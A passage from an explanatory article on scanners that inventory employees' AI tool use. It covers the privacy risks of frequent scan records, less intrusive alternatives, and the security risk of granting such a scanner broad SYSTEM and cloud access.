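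This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Over time, hourly records of an active agent show when somebody works. With eight scans a day, one employee could produce 1,760 records in 220 working days. The inventory needs only the dates when the scanner first and last detected the tool, so the company can delete the other records after a short time. Leaving out the employee's name does not make the data anonymous, because most laptops have only one user. The name of a tool, such as an AI companion, can also be revealing.

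Employers can start with less intrusive evidence, such as a list of OAuth permissions or a voluntary declaration, and scan laptops only where that leaves an important gap. They should also limit who can search the results and promise not to use them to judge how hard people work. Otherwise staff have a good reason to move their AI use to devices that the company can't scan.

### The scanner as a target

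A discovery tool may have more access than most of the AI it finds. Agent Detector runs as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows computer, because an ordinary account can't see other users' programs or some records of past activity. Cloud scanners may have permission to read stored files, and code scanners can copy every repository. An attacker who took over such a tool would gain its access and a list of the company's models, keys and connections. The Drift theft was a similar attack on a trusted supplier with access to many customers' data.

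One easy precaution is to give each source its own account with temporary, read-only credentials, so that someone who steals the code scanner's credentials cannot also use them to get into the cloud. Canale and Soulis warn that their scanner saves its reports in a place where ordinary Windows users can create folders, so it has to replace any folder it finds there with one that has its own access rules.

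Narrower permissions also limit what the scanner can find, so the company has to decide which accounts are worth the risk of giving it access. It may prefer to inspect a payroll system by hand once a year rather than give an outside supplier permanent access. Either way, the scanner needs its own inventory entry, with an owner, a list of everything it can read and a plan for revoking its access.
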